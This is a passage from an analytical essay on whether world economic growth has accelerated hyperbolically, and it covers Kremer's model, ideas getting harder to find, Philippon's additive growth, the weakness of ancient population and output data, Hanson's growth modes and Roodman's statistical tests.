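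The timing fits well. Frontier growth levelled off within a few decades of the fall in fertility, and growth in world population and output both peaked in the 1960s.

But the transition slowed population growth without stopping it, and there are now about five times as many people as in 1900. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, the growth rate of technology depends on the size of the population, not how fast it is growing, so technology should now be advancing about five times as fast as it did then. The number of researchers has increased even more than the population, because a growing share of people in rich countries work in research. Something must have offset the extra research effort.

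### Ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found evidence from industries, products and firms that research effort had risen substantially while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. In their best-known example, the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling at a roughly steady pace, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

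In the invention equation this means that φ is below 1. Suppose that the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, whatever happens to output. The growth rate of technology is δ·p^λ/A^(1−φ), with p now standing for researchers, and it stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. Technology therefore settles at a growth rate of

λ·n/(1−φ)

Economists call models of this kind semi-endogenous. In these models, the long-run growth rate of technology depends on how fast the research workforce grows, not on its size. A growing number of researchers produces steady growth, which is roughly what the most advanced economies have had since 1900.

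Davidson thinks the demographic transition, rather than steeper diminishing returns, was the main reason growth stopped accelerating. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still responded to output, even with ideas getting harder to find at the rate they did. After the transition, growth would have stopped accelerating even if ideas had become harder to find much more slowly.

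Kremer's equations largely support Davidson. Once the research workforce no longer responds to output, any φ below 1 leads to steady growth. The transition could not have stopped the acceleration alone, because φ also had to be below 1. With φ at −2.1 and α at two thirds, growth would not have accelerated whether or not population responded. Davidson's view therefore depends on land having a small share of output, which is a reasonable assumption for an industrial economy.

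### Growth by constant amounts

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, questions whether growth at the frontier has even been exponential. He studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, which economists use as a rough measure of technology. Since 1947, American productivity has risen each year by about 2.45 percent of its 1947 level. Because productivity is now much higher, the same yearly gain amounts to growth of less than 1 percent.

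Philippon tested whether productivity grows by constant amounts or constant percentages by fitting both patterns to the years from 1947 to 1983 and using each to forecast the years up to 2019. The forecast from constant amounts was good, while the one from constant percentages was much too high. Across 23 countries, ten-year forecasts that assumed constant percentages had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than those that assumed constant amounts.

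In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) ran a stricter test on American data going back to 1890, comparing exponential productivity growth with growth by constant amounts. They started with a 90 percent probability that the exponential model was better, then revised that probability according to how well each model predicted productivity ten years ahead. The data up to 1960 did not settle the matter, but by 2022 almost all the probability had shifted to the constant-amount model. The result was the same for most of the other countries they examined. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out growth that curves upwards more gently than an exponential.

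These results seem hard to reconcile with 150 years of steady growth in American output per person. Part of the explanation is that higher productivity leads firms to invest more capital, so output per worker rises by larger amounts each year even when the yearly gain in productivity stays the same. The rest comes from occasional jumps in that gain. Philippon finds one in the United States around 1930, as electricity and the combustion engine spread, and earlier ones in Britain around 1650 and 1830. The table gives the growth rates that his figures imply for each period. The British rates are rougher because he had to infer productivity from output per person.

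| Period | Productivity growth at the start | Productivity growth at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1650–1830 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| Britain, 1830–1914 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| United States, 1933–2019 | 3.3% | under 1% |

In each period growth began faster than before and then faded. On this reading, the steady American trend over 130 years is an average of growth that slowed gradually before 1930, jumped, and then slowed again. Philippon shows that an exponential curve fitted to American income per person misses the latest figures by about 13 percent, and that a quadratic curve fits slightly better.

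Philippon's evidence also complicates the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. That claim depends on measuring progress in percentages. If progress is measured instead by the number of components added to a chip each year, output per researcher has risen a great deal. But constant yearly gains still need explaining when the number of researchers keeps growing. If φ were 0 and λ were 1, ten times as many researchers should add ten times as much to productivity each year, and they haven't. Jones and colleagues accept that their model does not explain this.

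Constant gains today are also consistent with hyperbolic growth in the past. If φ is 0, the loop still accelerates growth for any positive α, as long as population rises with output. Kremer works through this case and finds that population growth would rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population.

### The prospects for renewed acceleration

If the demographic transition ended the acceleration, growth could speed up again once higher output again led to more researchers. Davidson mentions a return to very large families as one way this might happen, though nothing suggests that it will. Higher output could also produce more machines that can do research, in place of more people. Without a change of this kind, the historical trend gives no reason to expect faster growth, because the process that produced the trend has stopped.

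Semi-endogenous models predict a slowdown because the share of people in research cannot rise forever. Once it levels off, the research workforce can grow only as fast as the population. If the workforce's growth fell from 4 percent a year to 0.5 percent, technology growth would eventually fall to an eighth of its earlier rate, whatever the values of λ and φ. The United Nations projects much slower population growth over this century. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that rising population ultimately explains the recent steady growth, and he expects growth to decline unless AI advances a great deal.

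Davidson is less confident that growth will stay at 2 percent. Most models produce constant growth only if some constant has exactly the right value. With a fixed number of researchers, for example, φ must be exactly 1. A slightly higher value makes growth accelerate without limit, and a slightly lower one makes it fade. He takes this as a sign that the past century of steady growth may have been temporary, which makes both a slowdown and a new acceleration more plausible.

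Philippon's model also implies that percentage growth will fall towards zero unless there is another jump, even though incomes would keep rising by larger amounts each year. He puts the chance of a jump at roughly 0.5 to 1 percent a year, or 30 to 50 percent by 2100. For output per worker to grow 20 percent a year, the jump would have to raise productivity growth to about 14 percent, roughly four times the rate just after the jump of the 1930s. That jump was about four times as large as the one in 1830, but three jumps are far too few to establish a pattern.

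Others think the fastest growth is already in the past. The writer Magnus Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, expects growth rates to decline and eventually approach zero, which would leave the 1960s as the peak. He points to the widening gap between actual growth and Roodman's model, and argues that many technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors already turn about 90 percent of the energy they use into motion, so no invention can make them ten times as efficient.

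The worsening fit is the stronger of these arguments, and it is what one would expect from the broken loop. Physical limits matter less over the next few decades. Vinding cites the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation that if energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, meeting it would require covering all of Earth's land with solar panels in less than 350 years. At 20 percent a year, the same increase would take about 44 years. This limit would keep a boom in energy use short, but it would not prevent one from starting.

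## Are the ancient figures good enough to show a trend?

Nobody counted the world's population or measured its output before modern times. The figures behind the long acceleration are estimates that a few writers made in the twentieth century, often by adjusting one another's guesses. They are good enough to show that output grows far faster now than it did on average before 1800, but not to show whether growth sped up between the start of farming and about 1500, as it would have if it were hyperbolic.

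### Where the population figures come from

Most long-run series trace back to the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote popular historical atlases. Kremer took most of his figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from this book, and his earlier ones from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey.

Deevey assumed that the area people occupied and the number of people per square kilometre had both risen steadily for a million years. He later called his own treatment "not very professional". Birchenall (2007) points out in *Population and Technology* that Deevey's assumptions produce accelerating growth whatever actually happened.

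The figures for the farming era are hardly better. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Those 9,600 years include the spread of farming and the first cities. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reports that McEvedy and Jones based their population estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today.

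*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps after 400 BCE. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onward, yet they gave populations going back more than two thousand years. They assumed that Afghanistan had half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900. They gave 35 percent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. Portugal's population appears to grow by 39 percent in the fifteenth century, but because of rounding alone, the true increase could be anything from 19 to 58 percent.

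Where McEvedy and Jones had no other evidence, they based their population figures on how many people they thought a given kind of economy could support. They were frank about this, joking that they did "not often" pull figures out of the sky. An economist who uses their population figures to measure the economy is therefore relying partly on their assumptions about it.

Later series differ less from the atlas than one might expect. Angus Maddison, whose database is a standard source for historical incomes, relied heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500. Guinnane calculates that Maddison revised 23 percent of the atlas's country figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent for 1500. Newberry judges HYDE, a Dutch-led database of historical land use and population, the best source from 5000 BCE onwards, but finds it essentially identical to the atlas until the mid-twentieth century, apart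 from some regional figures whose origin he could not establish.

Kremer repeated his test on three other sets of population estimates, including Deevey's, and again found that growth rose with population. These results add less support than they would if the estimates were independent. McEvedy and Jones wrote that their world totals agreed with earlier ones largely because of how they had constructed them. One writer who started afresh put the population in 5000 BCE about eight times as high as the others did.

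The historian Sean Manning doubts that estimating world population in 6000 BCE has much value. Manning (2025) notes that scholars still disagree by a factor of five about the population of the Americas in 1492, and took decades to agree within a factor of two about that of the Roman Empire under Augustus. Even for 1800 to 1938, the usual databases have yearly figures for only a handful of mostly rich countries, according to a column in VoxEU.

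### How population becomes output

The output figures depend on the population figures. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, multiplied Kremer's populations by an estimate of income per person. In data from 1820 to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that the same relationship held earlier and used it to infer incomes from population growth. This gave average incomes of $344 a year in 10,000 BCE, $404 in the year 1, $512 in 1500 and $722 in 1800.

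Maddison preferred the simpler method of assuming that until 1500 income stayed constant near subsistence, the minimum people need to live. Roodman's starting value for 10,000 BCE rests on the same kind of assumption.

With either method, the output series contains almost no independent evidence about the ancient economy, so a hyperbola that fits world output before 1820 mostly repeats the fit to population. De Long's method can also count an error twice. If the population figure for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, and his formula then makes people look too rich as well.

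De Long's treatment of new products changes the modern part of the record too. He estimated that about three quarters of today's spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, so in his preferred series he multiplied the rise in income since then by four. He calls this step somewhat arbitrary. With it, output grows 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 instead of 59-fold, which raises average growth from 2.0 to 2.7 percent a year.

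Historians also object to the assumption that incomes were flat. In Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), the ancient historian Manning finds considerable evidence against De Long's assumptions. He points to places with real data on population and prices, such as medieval England and Babylonia under Persian rule, where wages tended to fall as population rose and recover as it fell. Such cycles are a good reason to distrust an income figure for any particular century, but they don't show that incomes were rising over thousands of years.

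### How much depends on the year 1

Kremer's main evidence that growth accelerated before industrialization is a comparison of two long periods. In his figures, population grew 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. A higher population in the year 1 would raise the earlier rate and lower the later one. The table shows both rates recalculated for different populations in that year, keeping his figures of 4 million for 10,000 BCE and 545 million for 1600.

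| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Growth per year, year 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 million | 0.024% | 0.16% |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 276 million | 0.042% | 0.042% |
| 298 million | 0.043% | 0.038% |

HYDE's compilers put the error in their figure for the year 1 at 75 percent either way, and the top and bottom rows apply that margin to Kremer's figure. Within that margin, the growth rate might have risen almost sevenfold or fallen slightly. The error for 10,000 BCE is larger, at 95 percent. If only 200,000 people were alive then, growth up to the year 1 averaged 0.067 percent a year, and the acceleration nearly disappears even with the later figures unchanged.

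McEvedy and Jones also chose their figure for the year 1 partly to suit a theory. Guinnane reports that they placed it about 100 million below the figure for the year 1000 because it then "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected. At a constant growth rate, a population rising from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 265 million in the year 1000 would reach about 180 million in the year 1, close to their figure of 170 million. Their figures therefore give nearly the same growth rate for the ten thousand years before the year 1 as for the thousand years after it. Nearly all of the doubling that Kremer reports comes from the six centuries after 1000, when population grew about 0.12 percent a year.

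Growth is also uneven within these periods. Kremer's table shows growth of 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 500 BCE, none between 200 and 400 CE, and no rate above 0.14 percent until the eleventh century.

Paul Christiano, who thinks a long acceleration is likely, made the same point about the year 1 in his discussion with Garfinkel. De Long's series shows output growing roughly fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. If output had grown at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000. With constant income per person, the world would then have had only about 13,000 people in 10,000 BCE. Nobody believes the population was that small, so growth must have been slower before the year 0 than after it.

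But if the starting figure is too low and growth between the year 0 and 1500 was only twofold, the same calculation gives 2^(10,000/1,500), or about a hundredfold. Kremer's figures imply growth of about 42-fold over those ten thousand years. Errors in the estimates could easily account for the gap between 42 and 100, so little evidence of acceleration remains. Part of the change in the result comes from stopping in 1500 instead of 1700, which leaves out two centuries of faster growth. Christiano provisionally accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use, but he thought this was a reason to be less certain of the long acceleration, not to reject it.

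Kremer defends the early data by arguing that ancient growth rates were so close to zero that even an estimate wrong by a large proportion is off by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point, probably less than the error for 1600 to 1650. This is a good defence of a regression over the whole record, which tests whether growth was much lower in the distant past than in modern times. It does not help with the farming era, because the difference between 0.037 and 0.073 percent is itself a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

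Garfinkel also used population data ending in 1700 to estimate B, which measures how strongly growth responds to size. The range consistent with the data ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which would mean steady exponential growth. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, B came out above zero, but mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming was only beginning.

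Roodman replied that any B above zero leads to a singularity, so rejecting a value of 1 doesn't settle much. Garfinkel agreed that it was more important to test whether B is above zero. His range includes both a B of 0.4, which would make growth hyperbolic, and no acceleration. Neither result deserves much weight, given how the underlying figures were produced.

### Radiocarbon, genes and Chinese records

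Archaeologists can estimate population without written records by radiocarbon-dating charcoal, bones and other remains, and assuming that periods with more finds had more people. In the regional studies that Garfinkel reviewed, population mostly rose in short bursts, which the researchers attribute to the start of intensive farming in each place. Growth during the millennia that contain these bursts was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. If that is right, the growth rate in the later period was not new.

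There are good reasons for caution about this method:

- Some remains disappear over time, so researchers have to correct for the loss of older material, and the corrections affect the growth rates.
- People who take up farming change how they live and what they make. Christiano suspects that a rise in finds may partly reflect those changes and not a larger population.
- It is unclear whether researchers dated the start of intensive farming independently or placed it where the curve begins to rise. Garfinkel concedes that he does not know.

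Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are close to useless for telling hyperbolic growth from a late jump in growth. He worked from published graphs and did not reanalyse the finds. The studies are only weak evidence against a smooth acceleration in each region.

Large populations accumulate more mutations, which is the basis for genetic estimates of their size. A population that shrinks to a few survivors loses much of its genetic variety and regains it slowly as it grows. Birchenall uses this to argue that sub-Saharan Africa had the world's largest population before farming, yet took up farming later than other regions. Under Kremer's theory, the region with the most potential inventors should have started farming early. Birchenall finds a similar mismatch after farming began, when Africa had more people than the Americas but fewer cities. Teotihuacán,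 in the Americas, was one of the world's ten largest cities in the year 400.

A population can be genetically diverse because it was large or because it is old, and current methods cannot fully separate the two. Birchenall therefore writes that Africa's population was the largest, the oldest or both. If it was only the oldest, Africa's late start in farming is not evidence against Kremer. Newberry concludes that genetic methods are not yet precise enough to track world population. They can still detect a very large change, and one study he cites found that population growth rose about fivefold when people took up farming.

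China has better written sources than most places. When the demographer John Durand graded one set of historical estimates from A to D, China's were the only estimates for years before 1750 to score above C. Christiano thinks the Chinese population series is the only one of Garfinkel's datasets that could count as evidence by itself. But the series contains large swings. In Kremer's figures, the population fell from 115 million to 86 million during the thirteenth century, the time of the Mongol conquests, and from 160 million to 140 million between 1600 and 1650, when the Ming dynasty collapsed.

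Kremer finds that Chinese population growth rose with population between 200 BCE and 1975, and that the relationship is statistically significant by 1750. But population explains only 30 percent of the variation in growth. Christiano argues that the series is compatible with continuous acceleration if one averages over the swings and allows for errors. He is probably right, but a series this uneven is also compatible with many other patterns of growth.

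### What survives

Some conclusions hold even if the population figures are badly wrong. The economist Lant Pritchett argued that income per person cannot have grown for long before the nineteenth century, because otherwise people in the past would have been too poor to survive. If incomes had grown just 0.2 percent a year from the year 1 to De Long's $722 in 1800, people in the year 1 would have been living on about $20 a year. If they had at least $300, still desperately poor, growth averaged no more than 0.05 percent a year. Incomes may have risen and fallen a lot in between, but average growth over the whole period must have been close to zero.

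De Long supports this conclusion with other evidence in a longer version of his paper, published by Equitable Growth (2014). Well-fed populations without modern birth control can grow about 2.5 percent a year, as European settlers in America did. World population grew only about 0.07 percent a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so most people must have been short of food and other resources. This inference is robust, although De Long describes inferring incomes this way as making data up "out of thin air". Even if the world had eight times as many people in 5000 BCE as he assumes, the growth rate only falls to about 0.035 percent. Skeletons are also consistent with the inference. Men in preindustrial societies were about 63 inches tall on average, compared with 69 today, with no consistent trend between the invention of farming and the industrial age.

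If incomes barely grew, output must have grown about as fast as population. For any population in 10,000 BCE within HYDE's margin of error, average population growth from then until 1800 works out to between 0.04 and 0.07 percent a year. World output now grows about 3 percent a year, at least thirty times its average rate over those twelve thousand years.

An earlier increase in population growth, around the start of farming, also looks secure. Kremer puts growth before 10,000 BCE at less than 0.00073 percent a year. Even if there had been just ten thousand people 200,000 years ago, instead of the several hundred thousand or more in his figures, growth would have averaged about 0.003 percent a year, less than a tenth of the later rate.

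The evidence is much better for England, though it covers a shorter time. The historians Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield estimated the population for every year back to 1541 by starting from the 1841 census and working backwards through records of births and deaths, with rougher estimates of migration. Wage records go back further. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson used wages and population to estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870, allowing for the way plagues raised wages by making workers scarce. They found no productivity growth before about 1600, growth of about 2 percent a decade from then until 1800, and about 5 percent a decade in the early and middle nineteenth century.

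English growth began to speed up well before the factories, but the estimates show no gradual build-up over the preceding 350 years. They can't establish whether the same was true of the world as a whole, because England was a small country that borrowed many of its techniques. They do show that the crude series can reveal little about when growth sped up, which is what distinguishes a long acceleration from a late one.

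### How much the forecast needs the ancient data

Garfinkel concludes that there is almost no evidence that the modern increase in growth continued an older hyperbolic trend. He also doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth before industry, because farmers could produce more by clearing land, acquiring draught animals and planting crops that had spread from elsewhere. Davidson agrees that the ancient figures are highly uncertain, but he thinks the feedback between ideas and population probably played an important part in long-run growth, partly because of Kremer's comparison of isolated regions. He still takes the hyperbolic models seriously for periods when more output led to more people.

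The forecast of a singularity does not depend on the ancient data. In De Long's series without the adjustment for new goods, output grew about 0.27 percent a year in the sixteenth century and 4.0 percent a year from 1950 to 1995, when output was about fifty times as large. Those two periods alone imply a B of about two thirds, slightly more than Roodman's 0.55 for the whole record, so removing everything before 1500 makes little difference to the shape of the curve.

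How far to trust the pattern of accelerating growth depends heavily on how long it has held. If it held for twelve thousand years, through the rise of cities, empires and industry, it might well be a general feature of human economies, but if it appears only after 1500, it could be the result of one unusual transition. Garfinkel suggests that part of the early rise came from a lucky accident, the arrival of potatoes and maize in the Old World from the Americas. The size of that effect is uncertain too. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian found that potatoes increased Old World populations, but when Guinnane removed the African countries whose figures they had derived by dividing up regional totals, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

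Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Davidson's and Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, thinks the historical data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, he accepts that clear evidence against the fit would undermine Roodman's projection, but he expects a replacement projection would still give a good chance of explosive growth.

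Weak ancient data also make the recent slowdown harder to dismiss as a brief pause. If the usable record begins in 1500, the period since the early 1970s makes up a tenth of it and includes more than a quarter of all the doublings of output.

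## Did growth accelerate smoothly or in a few jumps?

World output now grows at least thirty times as fast as it did on average before 1800. The growth rate may have risen gradually with the size of the economy, as the hyperbolic equation implies, while plagues and lucky inventions pushed it off course for centuries at a time. It may instead have held steady for thousands of years at a time and jumped twice, first when people took up farming and again when they built factories. Or the industrial revolution may have been a one-off change that is weak evidence about future growth.

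The ancient figures are too poor to show which of the three accounts is right, but the accounts lead to different forecasts. If the growth rate always rises with the size of the economy, the steady growth of recent decades is an anomaly that should end. If growth comes in jumps, steady growth is normal between them, and there may not be another jump.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modeled growth as accelerating in several jumps. He calls each long period of roughly constant growth a mode. The figures here come from his revision of May 2000. He started from De Long's output series, including its fourfold adjustment for new goods, and replaced the population figures before 10,000 BCE with two newer estimates: ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The resulting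 series has 54 points.

The half-million figure is doubtful. Roodman multiplied the land area by the population density given in the figure's source and got 9.65 million, and the scientist who had published the figure readily agreed that the paper probably contained an error. If the larger number were right, there would have been more people in 750,000 BCE than in 10,000 BCE, and the steady growth of Hanson's foraging era would disappear. The error may well be in the density, which is more than twenty times Deevey's. Either way, two population figures for a period of nearly two million years can hardly show that growth was constant.

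Hanson's first model adds up four exponentials:

Y = a₁·e^(g₁t) + a₂·e^(g₂t) + a₃·e^(g₃t) + a₄·e^(g₄t)

Each term behaves like a separate economy with a fixed growth rate. The faster-growing terms start out tiny but eventually overtake the slower ones. Total output grows at the average of the four rates, weighted by each term's share of output, so its growth rate stays nearly constant while one term dominates and rises as a faster one takes over.

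When a model simply adds exponential terms, their growth rates determine how quickly a faster term takes over from a slower one. If output had switched directly from doubling every 860 years to doubling every 15, the faster term's share of output would have risen from 10 to 90 percent in about a century. The actual speed-up took longer, and a sum of three terms fitted visibly worse. Hanson therefore needed an extra term that doubles every 58 years, which he found hard to match to anything in history.

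His second model lets the data determine how abrupt each switch is. It combines two terms, x and y, as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form and often use it for inputs that can partly replace each other. If a is 1, output is the sum of the terms. If a is very large, output equals the larger term and the switch is instant. A value near zero makes the switch very slow. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He suggests that farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

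| Model | Mode | Doubling time | Largest term from | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth of output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | – | 420-fold |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 270-fold | 180-fold |
| Sum | (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | 15-fold | 9-fold |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4-fold | 80-fold so far |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | – | 480-fold |
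| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250-fold | 190-fold |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold | 590-fold so far |

Hanson prefers the CES version, which fits slightly better with the same number of constants. Its industrial mode doubles output every 6.3 years, which is growth of more than 11 percent a year. The world has never grown that fast, but in the model the switch to this mode takes more than four centuries and reaches its midpoint in 2020. The model therefore implies that world growth is above 5 percent today and still rising. Actual growth is about 3 percent, and De Long's adjustment for new goods adds less than one percentage point a year on average, so the model overestimates present growth much as Roodman's does. Christiano, who otherwise argues against Hanson's approach, pointed out that steady modern growth should fit a series of exponentials, but that the recent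 slowdown fits Hanson's version poorly too.

### Forecasting the next mode

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumes that it will speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes did, and that the economy will grow by about as much before it arrives. In the CES model, dividing the latest mode's 6.3-year doubling time by each past speed-up gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He calls the estimate remarkably precise and the growth rate amazingly fast.

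The precision is misleading because the model contains only two economic transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. For the third speed-up, Hanson compares the growth of human hunting with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years after animals became common in the fossil record. He includes this comparison for reference and concedes that brain size is not directly comparable with output.

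That third case considerably narrows the forecast from a standard calculation, which treats the speed-ups, measured in doublings, as random draws from a single bell curve. With all three cases, the 95 percent range for the next doubling time runs from about three and a half days to seven weeks. With only the two economic transitions, it runs from about an hour and a half to seven years, which includes the possibility of no speed-up.

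The sum of exponentials gives a next doubling time of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years, depending on which past speed-up repeats. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19 percent a year, and it is the only one of Hanson's seven sample values close to 20 to 25 percent. It comes from repeating the smallest speed-up in the table, the step from the unexplained 58-year mode to industry.

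The dates vary just as widely. If the industrial mode produces as much growth as an earlier economic mode, it would end in 1963, 2032 or 2066 under the sum, and in 1976 or 1996 under the CES model. Three of those five dates have already passed. Using the sixteen doublings of animal brain size instead gives 2162 in one model and 2072 in the other. When Hanson counted only the growth of the dominant term while it dominates, he got 2067 and 2075 from the economic modes and 2120 from brains.

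Hanson checked his models by refitting them to data ending in 1900. The sum model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold in his series. The CES model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial transition around 2060, although its estimate of the new doubling time barely changed. This is a respectable result for a century-long forecast, but industrial growth was already under way in 1900, so the check does not test whether anyone could have predicted it before it began. Someone in 1700 who expected farming to produce as many doublings as hunting had would have dated the next transition more than a thousand years too late.

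The forecast has also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) suggested a transition within about fifty years to a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version of the paper gives a doubling time of days, reached within a century, though Hanson rightly adds that the past only "weakly suggests" it.

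### A single move away from land

Some economists explain the industrial revolution as a switch between two ways of producing things. Roodman lists about a dozen such models. A well-known one, *Malthus to Solow* by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, has an old technology that needs land and a modern one that does not:

old: Y₁ = A₁·K^u·N^v·L^(1−u−v)

modern: Y₂ = A₂·K^h·N^(1−h)

K is capital, N is the number of workers and L is the fixed amount of land. A₁ and A₂ measure how productive each technology is. Both improve at constant rates that the model takes as given, and the modern one improves faster. At first the modern technology is too unproductive to cover the cost of wages and capital, so nobody uses it. The old technology improves slowly, and the population grows enough to keep living standards flat.

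Suppose the exponent on land is 0.3 and A₁ improves by 0.02 percent a year. Population and output then both grow at 0.02/0.3, or about 0.07 percent a year, in line with the estimates for the millennia before 1800. Eventually A₂ rises enough to make the modern technology profitable. Workers and capital move into it, and land no longer limits output. If A₂ improves by 1.2 percent a year and h is 0.4, output per person grows at 1.2/0.6, or 2 percent a year.

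Growth in this model therefore speeds up a great deal, even though neither technology starts improving faster. It then settles at the new rate, and the equations don't produce a second jump. The model's weakness is that it assumes the gap between the two technologies' rates of improvement, which is what many people would most like to explain. In this example, the modern technology improves sixty times as fast as the old one because its constant is set sixty times as large.

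The one-off account does not depend on this particular model. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* treats the industrial revolution as a phase transition, in which some barrier disappeared or a new feedback began over a few centuries. Garfinkel leans towards this view and says the leading economic historians he has read do too. He thinks growth in each earlier era was more likely to have been irregular, with a rough ceiling on its rate, than neatly exponential.

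### What counts as a good fit

Any curve can fit any data if its errors may take any form. Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's post, writes a model as y = f(t) + e, where f is the curve and e is the error. The curve could then trace the Manhattan skyline and still fit, because e makes up the difference. A model has content only if it also restricts the errors. Usually they are required to be independent, so that an error in one period does not help to predict the next. If the data stay above a curve for a century and then below it for fifty years, the errors are serially correlated, and the curve probably has the wrong shape.

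Extra constants, or parameters, make it easier for a model to fit the data. Hanson's sum has eight (a starting level and a growth rate for each term), while a hyperbola needs at most three. Christiano explains that extra parameters count against a model because someone who believes in, say, three exponentials must spread that belief over every possible combination of growth rates and switching dates. Any particular combination therefore starts out less probable than a particular version of a simpler model.

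In Hanson's comparison, the sum of exponentials would still beat the best hyperbola after a conventional penalty for its extra parameters. He reports an average error of 1.8 percent for the sum and 10 percent for the hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. Under the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters, the sum would lose about 20 points for its extra parameters. It would gain about 185 points for fitting better if the typical errors differ as much as the averages do.

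But that score assumes 54 independent errors, and Hanson attributes most of the error to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. His hyperbola also follows a fixed path through two million years. Roodman's version includes lasting shocks, so output can move far from any fixed path without contradicting the model. A fair comparison would include such shocks in both models. Christiano expects Roodman's model to fit the Chinese population series better in such a comparison, despite having fewer parameters. He also simulated continuous but random growth and found that two exponentials joined together often fitted a single simulated history well. An apparent break in one region's record is therefore weak evidence of a real change in how its economy grew.

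### The tests

Roodman tested constant growth by forcing his model to use one average growth rate for the whole record. The million-year data decisively rejected this. But nobody in this debate believes in a single growth rate for all of history, and the result is not evidence against a sequence of exponentials with different growth rates.

His test of the hyperbolic model itself is more informative. For each date, he calculated where actual output fell in the range the model predicted from the previous observation. If the model is right, these positions should be spread evenly from low to high and follow no pattern over time. With one figure per decade after 1950, the positions are spread evenly enough to pass, though perhaps only because there are so few of them. But they follow a pattern over time, rising steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then falling at every observation from 1960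 to 2019. Seven independent values would come out in descending order only once in 5,040 tries. Picking out that stretch after seeing the data exaggerates how unlikely it is, but the model's errors are clearly not independent.

Roodman then repeated the exercise using only the data from before each date. The estimates often failed for the earliest dates and stabilized only around 1500. Output was still higher than the model predicted during the first century of industrialization and lower after 1960. When the model is fitted to data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, output in 1820 has a p-value of about 0.1, which means that if the model were true, a result at least this far from its prediction would occur about one time in ten.

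By itself that is mild evidence, short of the usual threshold of one in twenty. The model's ranges for each century are also so wide that one observation is unlikely to contradict it. Even so, Roodman accepts in the discussion that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be in the past. He had wanted to know whether the apparent bursts of growth could be noise around a smooth acceleration, and within his model they could not.

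Garfinkel asked whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. Using data up to 1700, his range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, so growth could have been exponential (B = 0). B became clearly positive only when he included data up to about 1750. He also fitted curves directly to the data and found that an exponential fitted better than a hyperbola with B = 1 from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution.

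That comparison does little to test a hyperbola with a lower B, which, as Roodman objected, would still lead to a singularity. Garfinkel proposed that, with accurate data up to 1700, the hyperbolic account would fail if B were significantly below 0.5. His actual range for B ends at about 0.5, so the result at most comes close to meeting his own criterion.

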